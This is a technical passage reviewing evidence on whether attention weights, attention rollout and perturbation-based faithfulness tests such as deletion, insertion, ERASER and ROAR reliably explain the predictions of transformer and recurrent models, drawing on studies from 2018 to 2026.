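The simple classifier did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than no weighting at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain real information about which words matter.

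### Which claims survive

The table shows that attention in these models wasn't arbitrary. It doesn't show that the weights were faithful, because the simple classifier tests whether the highlighted words are useful for the task, not whether the BiLSTM relied on them. The adversaries give a reason to doubt that it did. On IMDB, an adversary predicted as well as the original, although its weights pointed to words of little use to another model. Its hidden states must have carried the useful information to the positions it attended to. Training can therefore produce models whose attention doesn't show which tokens they rely on. An ordinary model may move information this way less, but its architecture allows it, and a reader can't tell from the heat map alone how much this has happened.

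Jain and Wallace's claim that very different attention can yield the same prediction therefore holds in a weaker form, for whole trained models and to a degree that varies with the dataset. Their original adversarial weights mainly show that a classifier's output does not determine many of its attention weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce these adversarial weights.

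The low correlations also hold up, but they are hard to interpret. Jain and Wallace said that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not a ground truth. Kendall's τ also counts every pair of words equally. In a long review, most words have almost no weight, so disagreements about their order lower τ even if both methods agree on the few words that matter.

Serrano and Smith's comparison is the most useful of these results for someone who wants to rank inputs. They too altered the weights of a trained model, which may have put the classifier under unusual conditions, but they removed items in the same way for every ranking, and the gradient ranking still needed fewer removals. Attention contained some information about importance, since it did better than a random order, but the gradient ranking was better and required a backward pass to compute.

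The title *Attention is not Explanation* thus claims more than the experiments showed, at least if faithfulness is a matter of degree. By 2021, the critique had led researchers to modify attention to try to make it more faithful, for example by encouraging it to select fewer words. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several such attempts, along with an objection from Bastings and Filippova, who questioned why the faithfulness of attention matters when other measures of importance already exist.

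### What changes in a transformer

None of the 2019 experiments settles whether raw attention weights are weak explanations of transformer predictions. Serrano and Smith noted that they had tested neither multi-head attention nor self-attention, in which the tokens of a text attend to one another, and that both might behave differently. In a transformer, residual connections also carry information past every attention layer. Still, the experiments suggest that attention weights may be weak explanations in transformers too, because attention was least informative when an encoder had already mixed information between words, and every transformer layer after the first receives tokens mixed in this way.

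Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, a twelve-layer text encoder. They used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector inside the model. A typical token's own input accounted for 30.6 per cent of its vector after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. For 30 per cent of the vectors in the last two layers, some other token contributed the most.

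So if a map of BERT's last layer shows a heavy weight on "key", that weight applies to a vector to which the word "key" may have contributed only about a tenth. The label still has some meaning, because texts in this experiment averaged 58 tokens, which makes a tenth about six times an equal share. Brunner and colleagues could also recover the original token from 93 per cent of the final vectors with a learned linear transformation, so a vector can be recognisable as "key" even when most of its information comes from elsewhere.

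### Why the weights are not unique

The same paper contains a proof that a head can produce identical output from different attention weights. Suppose one row of its attention matrix has weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for $n$ tokens. The head adds $\sum_j a_j t_j$ to the token's vector, where $t_j = W_h v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's projection. If the weights change by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, the output stays the same and the new weights still form a valid row as long as

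$$\sum_j \delta_j t_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \delta_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j$$

Each value vector has $d_v$ numbers, and projecting the vectors into a longer space cannot create new independent directions. The first condition therefore gives at most $d_v$ independent equations, and the second adds one more. With $n$ unknowns, the weights can change in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions without affecting the output. The third condition only limits the size of the change. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions is always allowed.

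Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose projected values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 also give 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. Later parts of the network therefore receive the same input from this head whether the middle token gets all of the attention or none of it.

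Heads in BERT and ViT-B/16 use value vectors of 64 numbers, so the result applies to any input of more than 65 tokens. The number of free directions in each row grows with input length, from at least 132 for ViT-B/16's 197 tokens to at least 447 for a 512-token text. For example, if two patches of sky in an image have the same value vector, a head's output depends only on their combined weight, not on how the map divides that weight between them.

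Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and called the remainder effective attention. In the example, all three sets of weights have the same effective attention, roughly 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers no longer sum to one, and in other cases some are negative. In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and become less correlated as texts get longer. In the middle layers, raw attention also peaks strongly on the separator token that marks the end of a text segment, a pattern later called an attention sink. The peak disappears from effective attention, so most of that weight had no effect on the heads' output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant called "efficient" attention, which also removes the ambiguity but keeps each row a probability distribution.

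*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) raises an objection similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's. The proof allows any weights that would give the right output, but a head must compute its weights from queries and keys. If queries and keys have 64 numbers each, the table of scores that enters the softmax can have at most 64 independent rows, however long the text is. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on IMDB, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each. Every alternative required a score table with more than 64 independent rows, so the head could not have produced any of them.

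This weakens, but doesn't refute, the claim that the model could have attended differently and reached the same result, because Bhardwaj and colleagues built the alternatives from random combinations. Random matrices almost never have the special structure that a head's scores must have. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had suggested but can still fail to be unique. The objection doesn't affect effective attention, since some of the weight in a long input can have no influence on the head's output whether or not the head could have distributed it differently.

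Even if a head's attention weights were unique, that would not make them a faithful explanation of the prediction. The uniqueness argument concerns only that head's output, and how the output affects the prediction depends on all the later layers.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why a language model sometimes uses a word it was told not to use. The study measured attention, averaged over heads and layers, at the step where the model either used the word or avoided it. Average attention to the instruction's key words was almost the same in both outcomes. In the cases where the model was under most pressure to use the forbidden word, that word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. "Do not" received 0.006 in both. According to the paper, attention weights indicate where information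 is routed, not whether the model uses it.

This is direct evidence against head-averaged attention, though not against every individual head. A few decisive heads could go unnoticed in the average. If one head in a layer of twelve increased its weight on the forbidden word from 0 to 0.12, the layer's average would rise by only 0.01, and averaging over layers would make the change even smaller.

Comparing failures with successes also shows only whether there is a correlation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes a more direct test, applied to GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models. It shifts attention, verifies that 16 to 24 per cent of it has moved, and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the verification, an unchanged output could mean that the intervention had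 failed to shift attention. The largest of these models has 3.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Outside researchers generally can't run such tests on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't give access to the attention matrices.

The translation experiment described earlier, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word test, measured how useful attention weights were to a second model, so attention's good result there doesn't conflict with these findings. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* cautions that attention weights should not generally be regarded as faithful attributions. All these tests used text or tables of measurements, but the argument about non-unique weights applies equally to images.

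Raw attention is still used as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention over the sentences of a court case to explain which statutes a model predicts. It defends this with Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one, and checks the explanations by removing the sentences with the highest weights to see how the predictions change. This check is better evidence than a heat map alone, but the result should be compared with the effect of removing sentences chosen in other ways. In Serrano and Smith's models, removing the items with the highest attention changed decisions sooner than removing random items, but ranking items by gradients often found a smaller set whose removal was enough to change the decision.

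## How does a perturbation test score an explanation, and what can distort the score?

A perturbation test checks an explanation by hiding parts of the input and recording how the model's output changes. The two most common versions for images, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE* (2018), by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko.

The deletion test starts with the whole image and records the model's confidence in one class. It then replaces the pixels or patches that the explanation ranks highest with a fill value such as grey, runs the model again, and continues down the ranking until it has replaced the whole image. The deletion AUC is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction removed. If the regions the model relies on are at the top of the ranking, confidence drops early and the area is small.

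Suppose a photograph has four regions, A to D, and a classifier is 0.9 confident that it shows a goldfish. One map ranks them A, B, C, D. As they disappear in that order, confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Each step removes a quarter of the image, so joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

$$0.25 \times \Big(\frac{0.9 + 0.1}{2} + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1\Big) = 0.275$$

A second map ranks the regions in the opposite order. Confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the deletion AUC is 0.575, so the first map scores better. The score depends only on the order of the regions, so a map that gave A nearly all the weight would score the same as one with the same ranking that put A barely ahead of B.

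The insertion test begins with an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a higher AUC is better. With the same fill as before, the first map gives confidences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and an insertion AUC of 0.575. This equals the second map's deletion AUC because both tests run the classifier on the same five images.

For vision transformers, *Learn to Rank* (2026) also reports positive perturbation, which removes the highest-ranked regions first, and negative perturbation, which removes the lowest-ranked first. Both measure top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct. With a good map, accuracy is low under positive perturbation and high under negative perturbation. Negative perturbation uses the same partial images as insertion, but in reverse order, so the two tests differ only if they fill the removed regions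 differently or record a different output.

### Scores for text

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers, defines two scores. Let $m(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted class given the text $x$, and $r$ the tokens that the explanation ranks highest:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and a higher score is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept, and a lower score is better. For the first map's top two regions in the goldfish example, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. *ERASER* averages each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, so the order of tokens in the lower half doesn't affect the result.

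Another option is Jain and Wallace's rank correlation with leave-one-out scores, which requires no cut-off but can't detect the combined effects of tokens.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) argued that such measures overlook whether a token supports the prediction or counts against it. They hid the token with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence changed in the direction implied by the weight's sign. Attention weights are always positive, which implies that confidence should fall, so they fail the test whenever it rises. Raw attention failed for 31 per cent of Yelp reviews and 40 per cent of questions about images. Multiplying attention by its gradient reduced these figures to 2 and 6 per cent. Explanations that failed the test scored nearly the same on sufficiency and the other standard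 measures as those that passed, probably because these measures average over many tokens.

### Agreement with people is a different test

Localisation tests compare a map with regions that people have marked, so they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. In the pointing game, for example, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box drawn around the object. If a classifier recognises a bird by the branch it sits on, a faithful map would usually score a miss.

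In *ERASER*, the two kinds of test clearly disagree on one task, where annotators marked the relevant evidence in reports of clinical trials. Attention in a recurrent model matched their markings with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.506, where 1 is a perfect match and random scores achieved 0.014. But attention's comprehensiveness was −0.002, against −0.001 for random scores. Removing the passages that attention ranked highest therefore barely changed the model's confidence, although annotators had marked many of them as relevant.

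The same distinction applies when a model is trained so that its maps overlap better with tumours. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, point out that better overlap doesn't by itself show that the classifier relies more on the tumour.

### What goes in the gap

A perturbation test has to fill the removed region with something, and the model may respond to the filler too. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that an oval region on a plain background might look like a balloon, so they started insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, they filled removed regions with a constant value, because a good classifier can often guess a small blurred region from its surroundings.

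Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* that the ranking of attribution methods by deletion AUC depended heavily on the fill. They compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs using ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image with small sliding filters instead of tokens. The rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

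They also proved that the problem exists for a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing pixel $i$ with zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best ranking uses the gradient $w_i$ times the pixel's value. If the test instead adds random noise $\xi$ to the pixel, the output changes by $w_i \xi$, and the best ranking uses the gradient alone. If a pixel has a large weight but is already black ($x_i = 0$), setting it to zero does nothing, while adding noise has a large effect. Each ranking is correct for its own test, because the two tests measure the effects of different changes to the image.

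Insertion gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues considered it no more trustworthy. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, measured by distance in the network's internal representation. The test starts from such an image, so it favours maps that quickly make the picture look normal again. They also found a trade-off among existing fills, because those that removed more information produced images further from the training data.

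Transformers offer another option, because they can process an image with some of its tokens missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows images that vision transformers still classify correctly with tokens removed, while ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked versions. Dropping tokens avoids filling the removed regions with an arbitrary colour, but a model trained on 196 patches may still behave unusually when it receives only 20. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead corrects the model's outputs for the bias that missing features introduce. It uses separate corrections for different amounts removed, because the bias varies with the amount.

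The fill matters even more when a method optimises the score directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises its maps for insertion and deletion AUC, and evaluates them with two kinds of perturbation because the choice of perturbation can affect the result.

### Retraining the model

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). This method replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to the model, and measures its accuracy.

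ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90 per cent of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but a retrained network reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original fall was therefore caused by the network's reaction to the altered images rather than by the loss of information needed for the task.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets to compare 18 methods and trained five networks on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three repetitions, which required 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the paper used CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images.

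A retrained network is also a different model from the one the map is meant to explain, and it may learn to use evidence the original ignored. ROAR therefore measures whether the highlighted pixels are useful for the task, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word classifier did for attention weights.

Retraining can introduce another problem, which *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. If the map is good, the test blanks out the object. The retrained network can then learn to answer from the position of the blank area, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. The paper's alternative, ROAD, fills the gap with noisy values estimated from neighbouring pixels, which makes the removed shape harder to detect.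 It skips retraining and uses up to 99 per cent less computation.

### Patch size and redundant evidence

The shape of the removed area affects the score even when the ranking is random. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each photograph in a bird dataset and retrained the classifier. Accuracy was 71 per cent when the missing half was scattered pixels and 28 per cent when it was a single rectangle. Scattered gaps leave the bird recognisable because neighbouring pixels are similar, but a rectangle can hide it entirely.

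Blurring a map causes the test to remove larger connected areas but adds no information about the model. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Rollout scores whole patches, so it may gain an advantage from patch size alone when a test compares it with a gradient map that scores individual pixels. Averaging both maps over the same patches before ranking the patches removes most of that advantage.

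Redundant evidence distorts the score in a different way. In a modified version of the four-region example, two regions each contain a goldfish and the other two are background. The classifier's confidence is 0.9 when at least one fish is visible and 0.1 otherwise.

| Ranking | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fish, fish, background, background | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fish, background, fish, background | 0.60 | 0.80 |
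| Fish, background, background, fish | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Background, background, fish, fish | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Average over all orders | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The ranking that puts one fish first and the other last gets the worst possible deletion score and the best possible insertion score. Deletion gives the same score to a ranking that puts both fish last. Hiding one region at a time doesn't identify the fish as relevant either, because hiding only one of them doesn't change the prediction. Rong and colleagues report that removing the most relevant pixels first often ranks methods very differently from removing the least relevant first. They attribute much of this disagreement to the shape of the removed area, but redundancy can also cause it.

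The last row of the table shows why a test needs a random ranking as a control. A deletion AUC of 0.60 is hard to interpret without knowing that random rankings average 0.67. When Hooker and colleagues included this control, plain gradients and two other common methods did no better than random.

### Which output and which class

Accuracy and confidence measure different things. If the model's confidence in the goldfish falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the goldfish is still its first choice, so accuracy doesn't change. But if the model gave the goldfish 0.45 and its nearest rival 0.44, a tiny change could make a correct answer wrong. Accuracy is therefore most sensitive to borderline images, while confidence can fall furthest on images where it started high.

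Confidence also makes scores hard to compare between models. In Petsiuk and colleagues' results, RISE had a lower deletion AUC on VGG16 than on ResNet-50 (0.098 against 0.108), which looks better, but also a lower insertion AUC (0.666 against 0.727), which looks worse. Both differences could arise simply because VGG16 was less confident.

The test must also specify a class. The predicted class is the natural choice for explaining what the model did. If the prediction is wrong, one can test the true class to examine what evidence the model had for it.

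A class-agnostic map such as rollout can still score well on the predicted class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, and the regions that contribute most to the CLS vector are often the ones that support the winning class, so hiding them lowers that class's probability. Suppose a photograph shows a large dog and a small cat, the model predicts "dog", and rollout ranks the dog first. The ranking works well for "dog", but in a test of "cat" it still hides the dog first, which may raise the cat's probability because the two classes compete. A good score on the predicted class therefore shows that the model used the highlighted regions, but not that the method can distinguish evidence for one class from evidence for another.

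### A test on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined both the fill and the role of class information in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Their model classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. One transformer processed each two-dimensional slice of a scan, and a second combined the slices. They kept 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing. The model's accuracy was only moderate, at 0.57.

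Poolpol and colleagues compared seven explanation methods. Last-layer attention and rollout do not target a particular class and apply to single slices, so the researchers weighted each slice's map by the second transformer's attention to that slice. The other five methods use gradients for a chosen class. They include Grad-CAM, which weights the network's internal features by their gradients, its variant HiResCAM, and a version of rollout that incorporates gradients. The researchers converted every map to patch scores, removed or restored 5 per cent of patches at a time, and recorded the model's confidence.

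For the gradient methods, the study repeated the deletion test with four ways of removing a patch: very dark values, very bright values, the scan's own minimum, and attention masking, which stops the transformer from using the patch at all. With the dark fill, hiding almost any patch disrupted the model, so a random ranking had a deletion AUC of 0.355 and all the methods fell between 0.346 and 0.358. With attention masking, the random ranking's AUC rose to 0.512 while the methods ranged from 0.336 to 0.447, so the test could distinguish them from chance.

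Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. The evidence is weaker for the best two methods, because gradient rollout was ahead of Grad-CAM by only 0.001 with the dark fill and behind by 0.010 with the bright fill, and their confidence intervals overlapped both times. There is much clearer evidence that the fill changed how far the methods scored from random.

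To compare the two families more fairly, the researchers also made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. The main results with attention masking were:

| Map | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
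| Grad-CAM, one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| Gradient rollout, one class | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient rollout, averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| HiResCAM, one class | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| HiResCAM, averaged over classes | 0.421 | 0.568 |

Rollout clearly beat the random ranking on deletion and scored about as well as class-specific HiResCAM, even though it has no information about the class. The best class-specific methods were well ahead of rollout, but lost their lead on deletion once averaged over classes. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of these methods' advantage comes from class information, not from a better way of tracing what the model used. The averaging may also have damaged the methods. After averaging, Grad-CAM was close to random, and the researchers don't claim their averaging scheme is the best one.

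Rollout and last-layer attention scored almost the same. Last-layer attention was 0.006 better on deletion and rollout was 0.003 better on insertion, but both differences were far smaller than the width of the confidence intervals. On these scans, combining attention across all layers was not measurably better than using the last layer alone.

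## Does rollout explain predictions better than the attention of a single layer?

Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers because an attention weight in a late layer applies to a mixture of tokens. On the breast scans, multiplying the layers made no measurable difference. Abnar and Zuidema reported a large advantage over last-layer attention when they introduced rollout, but in their results the attention of the first layer did almost as well as rollout.

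### The subject-verb experiment

Abnar and Zuidema trained an encoder to predict verb number. It had six layers, each with eight heads, and token vectors of 128 numbers, and it reached an accuracy of 0.96. They chose the task because the subject is clearly the word that should matter.

For "the key to the cabinets", the last layer's attention from CLS was spread almost evenly over the phrase. Abnar's (2020) blog post about the work, *attention flow*, describes a route from "key" to CLS that the last layer alone can't show. In layer 1, the position of the missing verb attended mostly to "key", and in layer 3, CLS attended mostly to the verb's position. Rollout multiplies those two weights, so it counts "key" as a source of what CLS received.

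To test more than a few examples, Abnar and Zuidema compared the CLS row of each map with two other measures of importance for 2,000 test sentences: blank-out, which replaces one word at a time, and the gradient of the output with respect to each input token. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the tokens are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over sentences. For rollout and flow, each column traces attention from that layer down to the input.

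| Compared with | Map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw | 0.69 ± 0.27 | 0.10 ± 0.43 | −0.11 ± 0.49 | −0.09 ± 0.52 | 0.20 ± 0.45 | 0.29 ± 0.39 |
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 ± 0.26 | 0.38 ± 0.27 | 0.51 ± 0.26 | 0.62 ± 0.26 | 0.70 ± 0.25 | 0.71 ± 0.24 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.29 | 0.70 ± 0.25 | 0.70 ± 0.22 | 0.71 ± 0.22 | 0.70 ± 0.22 |
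| Gradients | Raw | 0.53 ± 0.33 | 0.16 ± 0.38 | −0.06 ± 0.42 | 0.00 ± 0.47 | 0.24 ± 0.40 | 0.46 ± 0.35 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 ± 0.31 | 0.27 ± 0.32 | 0.39 ± 0.32 | 0.47 ± 0.32 | 0.53 ± 0.32 | 0.54 ± 0.31 |
| Gradients | Flow | 0.22 ± 0.31 | 0.31 ± 0.34 | 0.54 ± 0.32 | 0.61 ± 0.28 | 0.60 ± 0.28 | 0.61 ± 0.28 |

At the last layer, rollout's correlation with blank-out was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. The gap was much smaller with gradients, 0.54 compared with 0.46. Attention flow matched rollout on blank-out and did better on gradients, and Abnar and Zuidema considered it the more reliable of the two. They argued that both methods rest on simplifying assumptions, so following the attention weights strictly, as rollout does, does not necessarily make the result more accurate.

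With 2,000 sentences, the standard error of each mean is about 0.01, so chance in the choice of sentences can't explain a gap of 0.42. For explaining a single prediction, the standard deviations matter more. Raw attention in layer 4 had a standard deviation of 0.52 around a mean near zero, so its ranking agreed well with blank-out in some sentences and was nearly reversed in others. Rollout at the last layer varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.24, but many sentences still fell well below the average. All these figures come from a single trained model.

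### The first layer does almost as well

Raw attention in layer 1 had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out and 0.53 with gradients. Rollout, which multiplies the attention of all six layers, improved on these by only 0.02 and 0.01. Layer 1 plausibly did well because its columns still refer to single words, which no earlier attention has mixed. One couldn't have known before the test that this layer would do best, but the table doesn't support the claim that rollout is better than any single layer.

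The figures for rollout at layer 1 are stranger. With no earlier layers to multiply by, rollout is just the average of the first layer's head-averaged attention and the identity matrix. In the CLS row, this halves every weight and then adds ½ to the weight of CLS itself, so the other tokens keep their order. Yet the correlation with blank-out falls from 0.69 to 0.32.

Abnar and Zuidema don't discuss this drop, but it must come entirely from the rank of the CLS token. If they had left CLS out of the rankings, the two values would be the same, so they must have included it. After the mixing, CLS has at least half of the total weight and always ranks first.

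The formula for Spearman's correlation shows how large that effect can be. For $n$ tokens, where $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s ranks in the two lists,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose attention and blank-out rank the tokens identically, with CLS last. Moving CLS to first place in one ranking changes its rank by $n-1$ and pushes every other token down by one. The squared differences add up to $(n-1)^2 + (n-1) = n(n-1)$, and the correlation falls from 1 to $1 - 6/(n+1)$. This is the largest drop that moving one token can cause, and it does not depend on how well the two rankings agree on the other tokens. For 15 tokens it is 0.375, almost exactly the drop in the table. If the sentences were about that long, CLS must have been at or near the bottom in both raw attention and blank-out. In shorter sentences it could have ranked somewhat higher.

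The share that CLS keeps through the identity alone halves with each further layer, falling to 1/64, or about 0.016, after six layers. An equal share among 15 tokens would be 0.067, so the identity no longer guarantees CLS first place. Rollout's correlation with blank-out rises by 0.39 between layers 1 and 6, and a fall in the rank of CLS could account for nearly all of that rise. CLS may also still rank too high at layer 6, and rollout may order the words better than the correlation of 0.71 suggests. Removing CLS before calculating the correlation would show whether either is true. It would also be a more relevant test, since most people drop CLS before drawing a heat map.

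### Sentiment, pronouns and two agreement errors

Abnar and Zuidema repeated the comparison with gradients on DistilBERT, a smaller, six-layer version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. At the last layer, the mean correlation was 0.09 ± 0.21 for raw attention, 0.13 ± 0.20 for rollout and 0.14 ± 0.21 for flow. They called rollout and flow slightly better, but they used only 100 sentences, so each mean has a standard error of about 0.02 and a gap of 0.04 could easily be chance. Raw attention in layer 1 scored 0.12, again almost the same as rollout.

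Such low values don't necessarily mean that the maps are wrong, because other attribution methods also agree poorly with one another. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared rollout on DistilBERT with five other methods. These included LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for masked copies of a text, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. Across five datasets, the mean Kendall's τ between rollout and the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. On SST-2, τ between LIME and DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, was 0.06. Only pairs that share much of their calculation agreed clearly better, with τ from 0.39 to 0.60. In one film-review sentence, nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average τ between methods was 0.01 because they ordered the remaining words differently.

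Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention maps by their rank correlation with other attribution methods, and cited Abnar and Zuidema's paper as an example of this practice. Their objection is convincing for comparisons with gradients, which are just another estimate of importance, but weaker for comparisons with blank-out, which measures how the model responds to an actual change in the input.

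The same paper gives a possible reason for the poor results on SST-2. When Neely and colleagues made DistilBERT's attention uniform, its accuracy there fell only from 0.842 to 0.823. If the model can classify the sentences almost as well without choosing where to attend, its attention weights may contain little information about the decision, whether or not they are multiplied across layers. Uniform attention reduced accuracy more on MNLI, from 0.779 to 0.599. In this task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and it is also where rollout agreed best with the other methods. IMDB doesn't fit this pattern, because the model depended on attention even less there than on SST-2, but rollout agreed more with the other methods.

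Abnar and Zuidema also gave a 24-layer BERT two sentences, each with a masked pronoun. For "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", BERT preferred "his". Rollout and flow from the masked position gave more weight to "author" than to "Sara", which fits that prediction. Raw attention varied from layer to layer, and in the last layer it didn't fit. For "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", BERT preferred "her", but only flow gave more weight to "Mary" than to "John". Raw attention and rollout did the opposite. Abnar suggests that rollout exaggerates differences because it multiplies weights, which can turn errors in the approximation into a wrong ranking.

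The pronoun examples test plausibility, because nobody changed the names to see which one BERT relied on. "John" may have mattered as the alternative the model rejected.

Two examples from the agreement model are better evidence because Abnar and Zuidema did change the words. In one sentence that the model misclassified, rollout and flow gave high scores to a plural noun that wasn't the subject of the missing verb. Replacing it with a singular proper noun reversed the model's decision, so the highly scored noun had contributed to the error. In a correctly classified sentence about an "article" on "systems", both methods gave high scores to both nouns. Making "article" plural reversed that decision too, but the scores didn't show that the two nouns had opposite effects on the decision.

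### Choosing which patches to keep

*Attention-aware Semantic Communications for Collaborative Inference* (Im, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison on images, as part of work on saving bandwidth. A phone or similar device runs a small vision transformer, DeiT-Tiny, and a server runs a larger one, DeiT-Base. The small model scores the 196 patches of an image, the device sends only the highest-scoring ones, and the server classifies the image from those. This resembles an insertion test, except that the server's model processes only the patches it receives, so no fill colour can distort the result.

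Rollout gave higher accuracy when the device sent few patches, but last-layer attention averaged over heads was better when it sent enough to approach the server's full accuracy of 81.8 per cent. Im and colleagues attributed this to rollout's more uniform scores. The way they selected patches may also have contributed. The device sent the highest-scoring patches first and stopped when their scores added up to a set total, so the number sent depended on the size of the scores as well as their order. With last-layer attention and a total of 0.94, this rule selected 35 patches for a photograph of a small bird and 124 for one of a snow leopard. With nearly uniform scores, it would select almost the same number for both.

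*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (Im, Kim and colleagues, August 2026), by several of the same researchers, plots DeiT-Tiny's attention from the CLS token in each of its twelve layers. The attention was noisy in the early layers, settled on the main object in the middle ones and shifted towards parts of the background in the last. Last-layer attention therefore includes the shift towards the background, while rollout accumulates noise from the early layers.

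To fix this, they multiply the attention matrices from only a chosen range of layers. They searched for the best range by ending at layer 12 and varying the starting layer. For each range, they used DeiT-Tiny to select the top 60, 80 or 100 patches, and a much larger model, DeiT-III-Large, to classify the image from those patches. Starting at layer 7 worked best overall. When they replaced DeiT-Tiny with larger versions, the same search gave layers 5 to 12 for DeiT-Small and 7 to 12 for DeiT-Base.

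With these ranges, the method gave higher accuracy than either last-layer attention or full rollout for all three models, at the numbers of patches the system was designed for. It also did better than a gradient-weighted version of rollout on DeiT-Tiny and about as well on the other two models, without needing a backward pass. Some of this advantage may come from the search, because Im and colleagues chose the ranges using the same measure they used to compare the methods.

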